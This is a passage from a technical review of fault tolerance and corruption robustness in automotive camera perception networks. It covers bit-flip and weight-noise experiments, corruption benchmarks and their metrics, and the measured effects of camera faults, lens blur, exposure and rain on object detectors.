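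Their method, ReLUMax, modifies the ReLU, a common function that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each ReLUMax stores the largest value it produced during training. In use, it sets anything larger to zero instead of cutting it down to the limit. The team compared it with ReLU6, which has a fixed limit of 6, and AMMS, which uses value statistics collected after training. They scored the networks by mIoU, the average over all classes of the overlap between predicted and true areas, on real street scenes (Cityscapes) and scenes from a video game (GTA5):

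| Method | Cityscapes: mIoU with faults (%) | Cityscapes: critical errors (%) | GTA5: mIoU with faults (%) | GTA5: critical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51.6 | 23.1 | 64.3 | 19.2 |
| ReLU6 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 72.6 | 12.2 |
| AMMS | 68.0 | 17.3 | 76.1 | 7.6 |
| ReLUMax | 70.1 | 13.0 | 77.5 | 5.3 |

Without faults, the unprotected network and ReLUMax both scored about 72.5 per cent on Cityscapes and 78 per cent on GTA5. ReLUMax recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, but about one injected fault in eight still caused a critical error on Cityscapes' real scenes.

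The definition of a critical error may exclude some dangerous cases. Iurada and colleagues counted an error as tolerable if it changed less than 1 per cent of the pixels and no class appeared or disappeared. One per cent of a Cityscapes picture is about 21,000 pixels, while a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers at most 4,000. That pedestrian could vanish without making the error critical if another person remained in view. The experiment covered only one network architecture, and the team left tests of ReLUMax in a neutron beam to future work.

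### Noise in the weights

A master's thesis from Turin, Munir (2026), *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, compares patterns of damage in YOLOP, a network that detects objects and marks lane lines and the drivable area. Its main experiments add random noise to the weights instead of flipping bits. Munir arranged each layer's weights in a grid and disturbed a single weight, part of a row, part of a column, a diagonal trail ("bullet wake") or a dense cluster ("shattered glass"). He tested each pattern in 385 runs on each of five driving videos, varying the layer and noise strength. A run counted as a failure if its output differed too much from the fault-free output on any of several measures.

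The average failure rates were 0.7 per cent for columns, 1.9 for rows, 3.3 for single weights, 9.9 for bullet wakes and 10.5 for shattered glass. Lane lines were the most sensitive output. Object detection was more robust, and noise in a single weight never pushed it past a failure threshold.

The overall failure rates appear too low. In the city video, the bullet wake pushed the overlap of the lane lines below its limit in 73 runs, but the thesis counts only 42 runs as failures. Because the thesis defines a single violation as a failure, the rate should be at least 19 per cent instead of 10.9. The abstract also lists rows among the most harmful patterns, but the results contradict this. The ranking of the two large patterns above the other three looks more reliable, because it also appears in the separate measures. The noise was proportional to the normal spread of the weights, so these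 tests provide little evidence about the effect of a bit flip that produces a value like 10³⁸.

### Random flips and chosen ones

An error in a network's output affects driving only if the car acts on it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested for such effects in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated car started 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 miles per hour. They ran each of five fault types 20 times in each of four traffic scenarios, for a total of 400 runs.

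The team flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot's main network. Randomly chosen pairs caused no collisions. The team also searched the 100 most influential weights for the bits that most increased acceleration or steering error, and flipped them when the car was close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane. These pairs caused forward collisions in 24.5 per cent of runs and side collisions in 61 per cent. With the same search but random timing, the figures were 21.5 and 59 per cent, so the choice of bits mattered far more than the timing.

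The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The random flips affected only sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits, where many of the most harmful flips were. If the random flips were also tested in 400 runs, zero collisions would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.75 per cent. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because ordinary ECC can't correct two errors in one word, although it can report them. ECC will correct both errors if the bits are in different words, as randomly picked bits almost always are.

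The failure rates from these experiments look similar enough to combine, but they measure different things:

| Study | What the test changed | How it chose the place | What counted as failure | Failures without protection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One bit in one result | At random | Wrong class | 14.9 |
| Iurada and colleagues | Rows, columns or blocks of results | At random | Critical error in the pixel classes (Cityscapes) | 23.1 |
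| Munir | One or more weights, by adding noise | At random | Large difference from the fault-free output | 0.7 to 10.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two sign bits in the weights | At random | Collision | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two bits in the weights | By searching for the most harmful | Collision | 85.5 |

All of these percentages assume that a fault has occurred. To estimate failures per hour, an engineer would multiply the fault rate by the share of faults that corrupt the output and by the share of those corruptions that endanger the car. If a processor had 500 upsets per billion hours, 15 per cent of them changed the network's output, and 10 per cent of those changes were dangerous, the result would be 7.5 failures per billion hours (7.5 FIT). Replacing both shares with the 85.5 per cent from the chosen flips would give about 428 FIT, but that percentage doesn't apply to upsets caused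 by neutrons, which strike bits at random.

The worst-case figure is relevant to deliberate tampering, and it helps designers decide which weights need the most protection. Converting it into a rate for random faults would require knowing how many pairs of flips are harmful. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible pairs in a production driver-assistance network. Their search finds some harmful pairs but doesn't determine how many there are.

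## Choosing and running a corruption benchmark

Researchers usually measure how damaged images affect a detector by taking a public set of labelled images, corrupting them with software, and scoring the detector on both versions. Bit-flip tests instead target the processor and the network's weights. A corruption benchmark fixes the images, the corruptions, their strengths and the scoring method so that different teams can compare results. Someone testing a vehicle camera also has to check which real faults the corruptions resemble, because the designers of most benchmarks did not start from a list of such faults.

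### How the suites developed

The usual format for a corruption benchmark comes from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five severities. The digital group contains contrast changes, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic warping.

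*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets. The results are Pascal-C and COCO-C, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C, which contains street scenes.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, considered many of these corruptions unrealistic for driving. They designed 27 of their own for cameras and LiDAR and applied them to three driving datasets, creating KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. They tested detectors that estimate the position and size of objects in three dimensions. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks the labels or timing data for the other three. Eleven of the 24 change only the LiDAR data. The suite represents image-sensor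 faults with three kinds of random noise.

RoboBEV tests detectors that merge several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the surroundings seen from above. *RoboBEV* (2023) first described the suite, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) extended it. It has eight corruptions at three severities. Two of them, Camera Crash and Frame Lost, remove whole images to imitate hardware failures. Its dataset is called nuScenes-C, the same name as the dataset by Dong and colleagues, but the two share only the original images. A "nuScenes-C score" therefore cannot be interpreted unless the paper says which suite it used.

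Several newer suites have broader coverage. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts nuScenes data for detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR. A project page titled *real word corruptions* (sic) lists 16 faults of the camera, the ISP and the circuit board. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) combined those 16 with 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions and 24 from image-quality research. They labelled all 59 by cause and visible effect and released the result as COCO-Degradation. For *DRIVE-C*, a one-person project without outside funding, Aher (2026) recorded new driving footage and generated corrupted versions of it.

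### Averages and ratios

Michaelis and colleagues summarise a detector's results in two numbers, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = (1 / N_c) × Σ_c [ (1 / N_s) × Σ_s P(c, s) ]

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P(c, s) is the detector's score on images with corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruptions, and N_s is the number of severities. With 15 corruptions and five severities, mPC is the average of 75 scores.

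In Michaelis and colleagues' table, Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 80.5 on clean Pascal images and an mPC of 48.6. Its rPC is 48.6 / 80.5 = 0.604, so it keeps about 60 per cent of its clean score. It keeps 50 per cent on COCO and only 33 per cent on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues connect the Cityscapes result with the many small objects in street scenes. The Pascal figure is not quite comparable with the other two because they also average over overlap thresholds stricter than 0.5.

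A detector can have a high rPC and still perform poorly. Training Faster R-CNN only on COCO images repainted in the style of paintings raised its rPC from 50.2 to 65.6 per cent, but its score fell from 36.3 to 21.5 on clean images and from 18.2 to 14.1 on corrupted ones (mPC). The benchmark therefore ranks detectors by mPC, and users are asked to report all three numbers.

Other suites use the same idea under different names. Dong and colleagues' AP_cor is an mPC, and their relative corruption error (RCE) is 1 − rPC. RoboBEV's mean resilience rate (mRR) is an rPC based on the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. RoboBEV's mean corruption error (mCE) divides a detector's shortfall from a perfect score by that of a reference detector, DETR3D. DETR3D's mCE is 100 by definition, and a lower mCE is better.

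These averages depend on the mix of corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but none that covers part of the image. Noise and blur thus make up 7/15 of the mean. A change that raised AP by 6 points on those seven corruptions and lowered it by 5 on the other eight would still raise the mean slightly, by (42 − 40) / 15 = 0.13 points.

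### Where the scores stand

The first four rows below come from Michaelis and colleagues, and the RoboBEV rows from Xie and colleagues. RoboBEV's damaged scores are its clean scores multiplied by the mRR. The suites use different scores, so only rows from the same suite are comparable.

| Suite | Detector | Clean score | Mean score on damaged images | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
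| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| COCO-C | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7 |
| Cityscapes-C | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
| RoboBEV | DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 70.8 |
| RoboBEV | Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 55.0 |
| RoboBEV | SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 64.5 |

Sparse4D scores 12 points higher than DETR3D on clean images but no higher on corrupted ones. SOLOFusion, which uses a longer history of frames, has the best mean corruption error (mCE) of the detectors compared, at 92.86.

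On COCO-C, replacing Faster R-CNN's feature extractor with the largest version tested raised the clean score by 5.0 points and the mPC by 5.2. The loss from corruption stayed at about 18 points, but rPC rose from 50.2 to 56.6 per cent because that loss was a smaller share of a higher clean score.

The results from 2025 and 2026 do not form a single ranking. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests many COCO detectors but only at severity 3, so its figures can't be compared with an average over five severities. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) finds that four recent detectors (three YOLO versions and RT-DETR) all lose mAP steadily on COCO as severity increases.

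KITTI-C remains in use. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses it to test a module added to Focals, an existing camera-LiDAR detector, without retraining the detector. The module raises AP_cor by 3.36 points and lowers RCE by 3.83, but raises clean AP by only 0.10. These figures imply a clean AP of roughly 86. Extending the module from the camera to both sensors adds 2.59 points under LiDAR noise but only 0.84 under camera noise, so the average is a limited guide to performance under camera corruption. According to the paper, differences in test procedure also limit what can be concluded from its rankings.

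*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports AP for cars at moderate difficulty on KITTI-C and mAP over all classes on nuScenes-C, so its KITTI-C score does not cover pedestrians.

### Equal severity levels, unequal damage

Each suite sets its severity levels through the settings of its own software, such as the width of a blur or the quality of a JPEG file. Becker and colleagues measured the results on COCO images with several measures of image quality, including PSNR, in which a lower value means a larger change. Some of their values, in decibels, are:

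| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C style | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet-C style | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transform, ImageNet-C style | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
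| Linear contrast change, image-quality set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 0.9 | 31.3 |

Severity level 3 of one Gaussian blur implementation is as strong as level 1 of another. Among ImageNet-C-style corruptions, the strongest JPEG compression changes the image less than the weakest Gaussian noise, and the elastic transform is stronger at level 1 than at level 5.

The contrast row looks like a mistake. Its PSNR of 0.9 means a typical error of about 230 grey levels out of 255, almost the difference between black and white. No ordinary contrast change does that, so a fault in the software or the measurement seems more likely. Five other corruptions in the image-quality set have a PSNR of 50 at every level, which means the images are practically unchanged. Including them would raise the detector's average score.

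Corruptions matched for PSNR would still not be equally hard for a detector. Michaelis and colleagues compared rPC on Pascal-C with how much the corruptions changed pixel values and found a weak positive correlation (0.45), so detectors tended to cope slightly better with larger changes. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave the outlines of objects intact, whereas impulse noise alters a few pixels drastically and does a lot of harm.

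Where physical units exist, they are more useful than numbered severities such as "fog, severity 3", because an engineer can compare them with a weather record. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog, grades the fog by its attenuation coefficient β. The share of light that reaches the camera from a car at distance d is e^(−βd). At 50 metres, this is 78 per cent for a β of 0.005 per metre, 61 per cent for 0.01 and 37 per cent for 0.02. Faster R-CNN's AP falls from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at these three levels.

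For sensor noise, the equivalent is the noise model in electrons. The hot sensor in the earlier example had noise of 3.9 grey levels on the pedestrian's dark coat. The mildest Gaussian noise in the table has a PSNR of 22.3, which corresponds to about 19 grey levels, five times as much. An mPC for noise therefore measures performance in much noisier conditions than that example, and a detector could score badly but still work acceptably with a warm camera.

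### Matching real faults to simulated ones

The table below compares faults from earlier sections with the nearest corruption in these suites. The ratings are judgements based on how each corruption works, and no one has checked them against damaged cameras. "ImageNet-C" stands for all the suites that use its corruptions, and "16-fault list" stands for *real word corruptions*.

| Real fault | Nearest suite corruption | Match | Main difference |
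|---|---|---|---|
| Lens out of focus | Defocus blur (ImageNet-C), focus motor damage (16-fault list) | Good | Real blur can vary across the picture |
| Failed ISP step | White balance, gamma, black level and others (16-fault list) | Good | Each camera's ISP differs |
| Dead camera or lost frames | Camera Crash, Frame Lost (RoboBEV) | Good | The mildest crash already removes two of six cameras |
| Mud on the glass | Spatter (ImageNet-C), lens obstruction (16-fault list) | Partial | Real mud stays in place from frame to frame |
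| Ice on the windscreen | Frost (ImageNet-C) | Partial | The software blends in a photograph of frost |
| Camera turned in its mount | Spatial misalignment (KITTI-C) | Partial | The software applies random errors, while a real mount stays turned |
| Late or frozen frame | Temporal misalignment (nuScenes-C of Dong and colleagues) | Partial | Applies to cameras paired with LiDAR |
| Hot and dead pixels | Impulse noise (ImageNet-C), bad-pixel correction damage (16-fault list) | Partial | Real defects keep their positions |
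| Noise in the raw data | Gaussian and shot noise (ImageNet-C) | Poor | The software adds noise after the ISP, so neighbouring pixels stay independent |
| Bands from the power supply | Gaussian noise (ImageNet-C) | Poor | Real bands give a whole row the same error |
| Condensation | Fog (ImageNet-C) | Poor | No halos around lamps |
| Windscreen distortion | Elastic transform (ImageNet-C) | Poor | Irregular warping instead of a smooth, fixed one |
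| Colour stripes | None; transfer-harness faults (16-fault list) are closest by cause | None | A simulation must remove rows before demosaicing |
| Stitched frames | None | None | Needs two successive frames |
| Flickering LED signs | None | None | Needs a sequence and the timing of the lamp |
| Bit flips in the network | None | None | The picture itself is sound |

The faults that the suites match well mostly affect the whole picture evenly. The suites do worst on faults that depend on the raw data, the order of the rows or the previous frame, because their source datasets, COCO and Pascal, contain single, finished photographs. Becker and colleagues list temporal effects such as flicker and repeated frames in their classification, but their experiments treat every picture separately.

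In tests of windscreen distortion, the elastic transform moves the objects in the picture but not their reference boxes, so a detector that correctly finds a displaced car gets a lower score. To test a windscreen, an engineer should apply a measured distortion map to both the picture and the boxes, then check separately whether the displacement would cause errors in the software that estimates the car's position.

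Colour stripes and stitched frames need a separate simulator, which can drop rows from raw frames and run the ISP on the result. Raw-domain noise also needs a simulator that runs the ISP on raw frames, but without dropping rows.

### Running the test

1. Fix the clean baseline. Every later figure depends on it, so the detector's weights, image size and scoring rules must stay the same throughout. The network must not have seen the test images before. Xie and colleagues retrained two detectors because their starting weights came from training that included the nuScenes validation pictures. It also matters which sensors are in use. In RoboBEV's darkness test, the detector BEVFusion kept 26 per cent of its clean NDS with cameras alone and 95 per cent with LiDAR as well. The second figure looks reassuring, but at 0.679 the combined system did worse than LiDAR alone, which scored 0.693.

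2. Choose the corruptions from the fault list and not from the menu of the software. A tester whose list includes supply noise and colour stripes will have to write those two. A standard suite is still worth running beside them, because it allows comparison with published detectors.

3. Set the severities in physical units if possible, and otherwise measure them. Becker and colleagues' software does this on a sample of images, and a glance at the results would expose a corruption that does nothing. Using level 3 alone saves time but hides the point at which a detector fails.

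4. Keep the test corruptions out of training. Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the 15, and provide four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. The separation is never perfect, because a network tuned on speckle noise will probably also improve on shot noise. *RESBev* (2026) trains on five disturbances and tests on those and five new ones. Frame Lost is in training and Camera Crash is new, yet both remove camera images, so success on the second is weaker evidence of general robustness than success on snow.

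5. Fix the random seeds, the starting values from which software generates its random numbers. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) reuses the same seeds and evaluation scripts for every version of its detector. Each version then faces exactly the same noise, and a difference of half a point can't come from one of them having drawn easier pictures. Repeating the test with a few other seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

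6. Report each corruption separately as well as the mean. BEVerse, another of the RoboBEV detectors, keeps 68 per cent of its clean score in Camera Crash but only 13 per cent in darkness, in its smaller version. Its average of 49 per cent describes neither. Separate figures also let readers check the arithmetic. For the larger version, Xie and colleagues give an mCE of 117.82 in one table and 107.82 in another, and the eight individual values show that the second is correct.

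Applying 15 corruptions at five severities to all 5,000 COCO validation images produces 375,000 images. Some researchers save time by giving each image just one corruption at one severity. That leaves about 67 images for each of the 75 combinations, which is enough for a rough overall score but too few to evaluate a class that appears in one image out of 50.

A report on tests of combined faults also needs to state the order in which the faults were applied. Blurring an image after adding noise smooths away noise that would otherwise stay at full strength. In a real camera, blur from the lens always comes before noise from the sensor.

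Testers should also record recall at the car's own confidence threshold, because AP does not take that threshold into account. Doing so adds almost no work. Becker and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, a threshold that is normal for a benchmark but lower than a car is likely to use.

### Do synthetic results predict real ones?

The most direct evidence that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025). They tested many semantic segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, first on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, then on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The mean scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.759, and the team concluded that synthetic corruptions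 are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks.

Single corruptions agreed much less consistently:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.349 means scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog. Scores in synthetic frost were a better predictor. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures brighter.

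Even the overall correlation of 0.759 may partly reflect the general quality of the networks. A better network tends to score higher on every test, and Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found that clean scores closely track scores on corrupted data. Two tests could therefore correlate well even if neither measured robustness. Comparing the share of its clean score that each network keeps on corrupted data would remove much of this effect.

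A correlation also doesn't measure how much performance a detector loses. If three detectors had APs of 50, 45 and 40 on synthetic damage and 30, 25 and 20 on real damage, the correlation would be perfect. A tester could safely use the synthetic scores to pick the best of the three, but would overestimate its AP on real damage by 20 points.

Michaelis and colleagues added repainted copies of the pictures to the training set, which raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on Cityscapes-C from 12.2 to 17.2. The same method on BDD100K, a large set of real driving videos, raised AP at night from 21.5 to 22.5 and in snow from 23.6 to 24.2. These gains in real conditions were much smaller than the gain on Cityscapes-C. The rain results are less informative because many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads.

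As a counterexample, their tables show that training on repainted pictures alone raised mPC on Cityscapes-C to 14.7 but lowered AP at night on BDD100K to 16.8. Choosing between this recipe and ordinary training by the benchmark score would have given the worse detector for night driving.

Evidence from aviation is mildly encouraging. *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2024) reports that further training on synthetically corrupted images improved a detector's performance in real flights. This supports using such corruptions for training, but it doesn't show that they predict how much a given fault will reduce a detector's performance.

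These comparisons cover weather, light or a change of scene, but not hot sensors, dirty lenses or disturbed cables, so they offer little support for using the suites to predict the effect of camera faults. Becker and colleagues found that simulated camera and circuit-board faults cause abrupt failures that the conventional corruptions don't represent well. This is a reason to expect weaker agreement for faults than for snow, although the experiment didn't test real faults. To check a particular fault, a tester could film the same scenes with a working camera and a faulty one, measure the strength of the damage, and compare the real loss in AP with the loss from a simulation of equal strength.

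## What ordinary camera faults do to detectors

Most corruption suites test generic noise, blur and weather. Ceccarelli and Secci instead listed camera faults, simulated them, measured the effect on six car detectors, and then repeated some of the faults in a driving simulator. Other groups have used real pictures to study single causes, such as rain or an out-of-focus lens.

### Six detectors and 130 fault settings

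The detector experiment used road images from KITTI. Four of the detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50) use a single camera. DSGN and Disp R-CNN use stereo pairs, which are images from two side-by-side cameras, and also estimate 3D boxes. For these two, the software damaged only one image in each pair. It applied each of 130 fault settings to the same 480 images, or 500 for the stereo detectors. The experiment measured each detector's average precision (AP) for cars.

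A detected box counted only if its IoU with the true box reached 0.7, KITTI's usual but strict threshold for cars. If the true box is 60 pixels wide and 40 tall, and the detector places a box of the same size 12 pixels to one side, the IoU is 0.67. The car counts as missed, though it would count as found at a threshold of 0.5. Some of the losses below may therefore come from misplaced boxes rather than overlooked cars.

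Dead pixels and banding did the least harm. The dead-pixel settings ranged from one black pixel to 500, plus one or three complete lines. The largest loss was about 4 points, when 500 dead pixels lowered ResNet50's score from 88 to 84 per cent. The worse of two banding patterns lowered its score by the same amount. A KITTI picture has roughly 466,000 pixels, so 500 are about 0.1 per cent, five times the share of corrected pixels in the astronomy camera described earlier. This suggests that ordinary numbers of defects do little harm. However, the software blackened pixels in the finished picture, so it couldn't reproduce the blocks of false colour that demosaicing makes from a defective raw value.

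A loss of one or two points means little in this experiment, because every detector scored higher with at least one fault than on clean pictures. Mild blur raised DSGN's AP for two-dimensional boxes from 89.7 to 91.8. A vertical line of dead pixels raised Disp R-CNN's AP for three-dimensional boxes from 57.9 to 63.1. Ceccarelli and Secci dismiss the gains as small fluctuations, though they treat the Disp R-CNN gain as a partial exception.

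Secci and Ceccarelli (2020) simulated scratches, dirt and raindrops by laying pictures of each over road scenes. The table gives the AP from the extended version of their paper, *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. The lower figure in each pair is for the most harmful overlay, and the higher one is the average over all overlays of that kind.

| Detector | Clean | Broken lens | Dirt | Raindrops |
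|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 68 / 83 | 78 / 86 | 38 / 71 |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 69 / 83 | 74 / 84 | 33 / 67 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 72 / 87 | 78 / 88 | 41 / 74 |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 60 / 82 | 78 / 86 | 21 / 67 |
| DSGN, two-dimensional boxes | 90 | 87 / 89 | 88 / 90 | 81 / 87 |
| DSGN, three-dimensional boxes | 71 | 64 / 69 | 66 / 69 | 50 / 62 |

Dirt lowered the single-camera detectors' scores by only one or two points on average, but the worst dirt overlay lowered them by 9 to 12. Raindrops lowered them by 15 to 21 points on average and by up to 67. The choice of overlay evidently matters as much as the type of fault, so a claim that a detector "tolerates dirt" is incomplete unless it specifies how much dirt there was and where.

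Flare reduced FastBox's score from 87 to 60 per cent and SqueezeDet+'s from 89 to 57. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because the other camera's image was still clean. This advantage could be smaller on the road than in the experiment, because both cameras face the same sun.

The heaviest losses came mainly from faults that changed all or much of the picture. When the software averaged each pixel over a 10-by-10 square, no detector reached an AP of 60 per cent, although a person could still make out the vehicles. Extreme brightness, ice and condensation also caused severe losses. Uncorrected chromatic aberration, which puts coloured fringes on edges, generally did too, even for the stereo detectors.

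This may be because a detector can recognise a car from many local cues, such as the wheels, the windows and the shadow underneath. A dead pixel spoils at most one of these cues, whereas blur weakens all of them on every car in the picture. Drops and ice do an intermediate amount of harm, which depends on how many cars they cover.

### Three results to treat with care

Removing colour to simulate a failed Bayer filter took most detectors below 10 per cent. This is surprising, because a grey picture keeps its outlines and most of its texture, but the cause may be the way colour was removed. The setting is described as multiplying the red, green and blue values by 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140. A correct conversion to grey then adds the three products and uses the sum in every channel. Without that addition, a light grey pixel of 200, 200, 200 becomes 60, 117, 23, which is dark green. If the software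 left the addition out, the detectors received pictures less than half as bright with a strong colour cast, and the result is weak evidence about how they handle grey pictures. DSGN, which still had one working camera, lost only about 3 points for two-dimensional boxes and 19 for three-dimensional ones.

Without demosaicing, all four single-camera detectors had an AP of zero and DSGN crashed. But the simulation also enlarged the image, which Ceccarelli and Secci give as the reason some detectors could not process it. Disp R-CNN could process it, and kept an AP of 89.5 for two-dimensional boxes but lost about 15 points for three-dimensional ones. The zeros show that the wrong image size breaks a detector, and a simple check on dimensions would catch that error.

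AP fell steadily as noise strength increased over ten settings from 0.2 to 5. The software in the 2020 paper added speckle noise, whose strength is expressed as a multiple of the pixel's own value. If the strengths here are defined the same way, 0.2 corresponds to a raw signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 / (2.2 × 0.2) = 2.3 under the gamma curve used earlier. That is noisier than the pedestrian's dark coat on a hot sensor, where the ratio was 3.7, so most of the settings would be far outside the range of a working camera.

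### Real lenses and exposure times

Averaging pixels over a square is a crude model of lens blur. In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) created a dataset of raw images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 metres away, with varying amounts of defocus. They ran six detectors on it to find the minimum sharpness each needed at each distance. Blur impaired the detection of small objects disproportionately, and some detectors tolerated it better than others.

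Blur affects distant pedestrians more because they cover fewer pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers 85 by 25 pixels at 20 metres, but only 17 by 5 at 100 metres. A blur 5 pixels wide is therefore a fifth of the pedestrian's width at 20 metres and the full width at 100 metres. Averaging results over all distances hides this difference, although a car at speed needs to detect pedestrians while they are still far away.

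Molloy and colleagues also found that the relationship between blur and detection is much more complex than earlier studies suggested. They attribute this to three properties of real lenses. With field curvature, the centre and corners of the picture come into focus at different lens positions, so a shift that blurs one can sharpen the other. Chromatic aberration makes different colours focus at different distances. With astigmatism, edges in one direction can be sharp while edges at right angles are soft. The KITTI experiment used a single blur width for the whole picture, which reproduces none of these effects.

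A camera that leaves the factory in focus can also lose focus later. *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance* (Pandey, Kühn and colleagues, 2025) identifies ageing and temperature changes as causes, calls defocus one of the major reasons for degraded camera data, and compares several pre-trained detectors under defocus. Testing sharpness only on a new camera at room temperature is therefore not enough.

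A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio but increases motion blur. Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres per second, 10 metres from the same camera. The cyclist's image moves at 500 pixels per second, so it smears over 5 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and 10 pixels in a 20-millisecond one. Doubling the exposure of the dim pixel from the noise model raises its signal-to-noise ratio from 8.8 to 12.6. The longer exposure therefore makes a parked car in the dark easier to detect, but makes the cyclist harder to detect.

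Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, studied this trade-off under several lighting conditions and found that traditional measures of image quality correlated poorly with computer vision performance. An engineer who tunes the exposure for the best-looking picture may therefore choose the wrong setting for the detector. The best exposure also depends on how fast the relevant objects move across the picture, so no single balance between the two harms suits every scene.

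### Rain on newer detectors

In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) tested more recent detectors than the six KITTI ones, including four sizes of YOLOv8, the transformer-based DETR and the real-time detector RTMDet, along with the older Faster R-CNN. They compared 2,903 daytime pictures labelled "rainy" in the driving dataset BDD100K with 27,365 labelled clear, overcast or cloudy.

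Overall, rain made hardly any difference. Faster R-CNN's AP at an overlap of 0.5 fell from 0.39 to 0.38, while the medium YOLOv8 rose from 0.311 to 0.313. The size of the objects mattered more. The following scores average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

- Small objects lost 0.003 with every detector.
- Medium objects generally did slightly better in rain. The largest YOLOv8 went from 0.264 to 0.272.
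- Large objects did worse. RTMDet had the steepest drop, from 0.512 to 0.448.

In rain, all the detectors made fewer classification errors, and all except DETR made slightly more errors in placing the box. Brophy and colleagues measured less detail in the background around objects in rainy pictures, while the detail in the objects themselves hardly changed. They speculate that this might make medium objects stand out better. Large objects take up more of the picture, so drops on the glass are more likely to cover part of them.

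The apparent conflict with the KITTI experiment, in which one raindrop overlay took ResNet50 from 88 to 21 per cent, arises because the two tests measured different things. The overlay put drops over the view and left the scene behind it unchanged. The "rainy" label in BDD100K covers everything from heavy rain with drops on the windscreen to a wet road with no visible rain, a problem Michaelis and colleagues also noticed in this dataset. A few badly obscured pictures among many mild ones would barely affect the average.

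The rainy and dry pictures also show different streets and traffic. If the rainy ones contained fewer half-hidden cars, the easier scenes could offset a real loss from the rain. The overlay experiment avoids this by using the same scenes throughout, but there is no proof that its drops resemble real ones. Filming the same stretch of road wet and dry would reduce the problem without removing it, because traffic and light never repeat exactly.

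For a driver-assistance camera, a detector's performance on the worst images matters more than its average over a rainy day. Brophy and colleagues call for datasets with much more detailed weather labels, which would let testers score heavy rain or drops on the glass separately.

### How training affects the results

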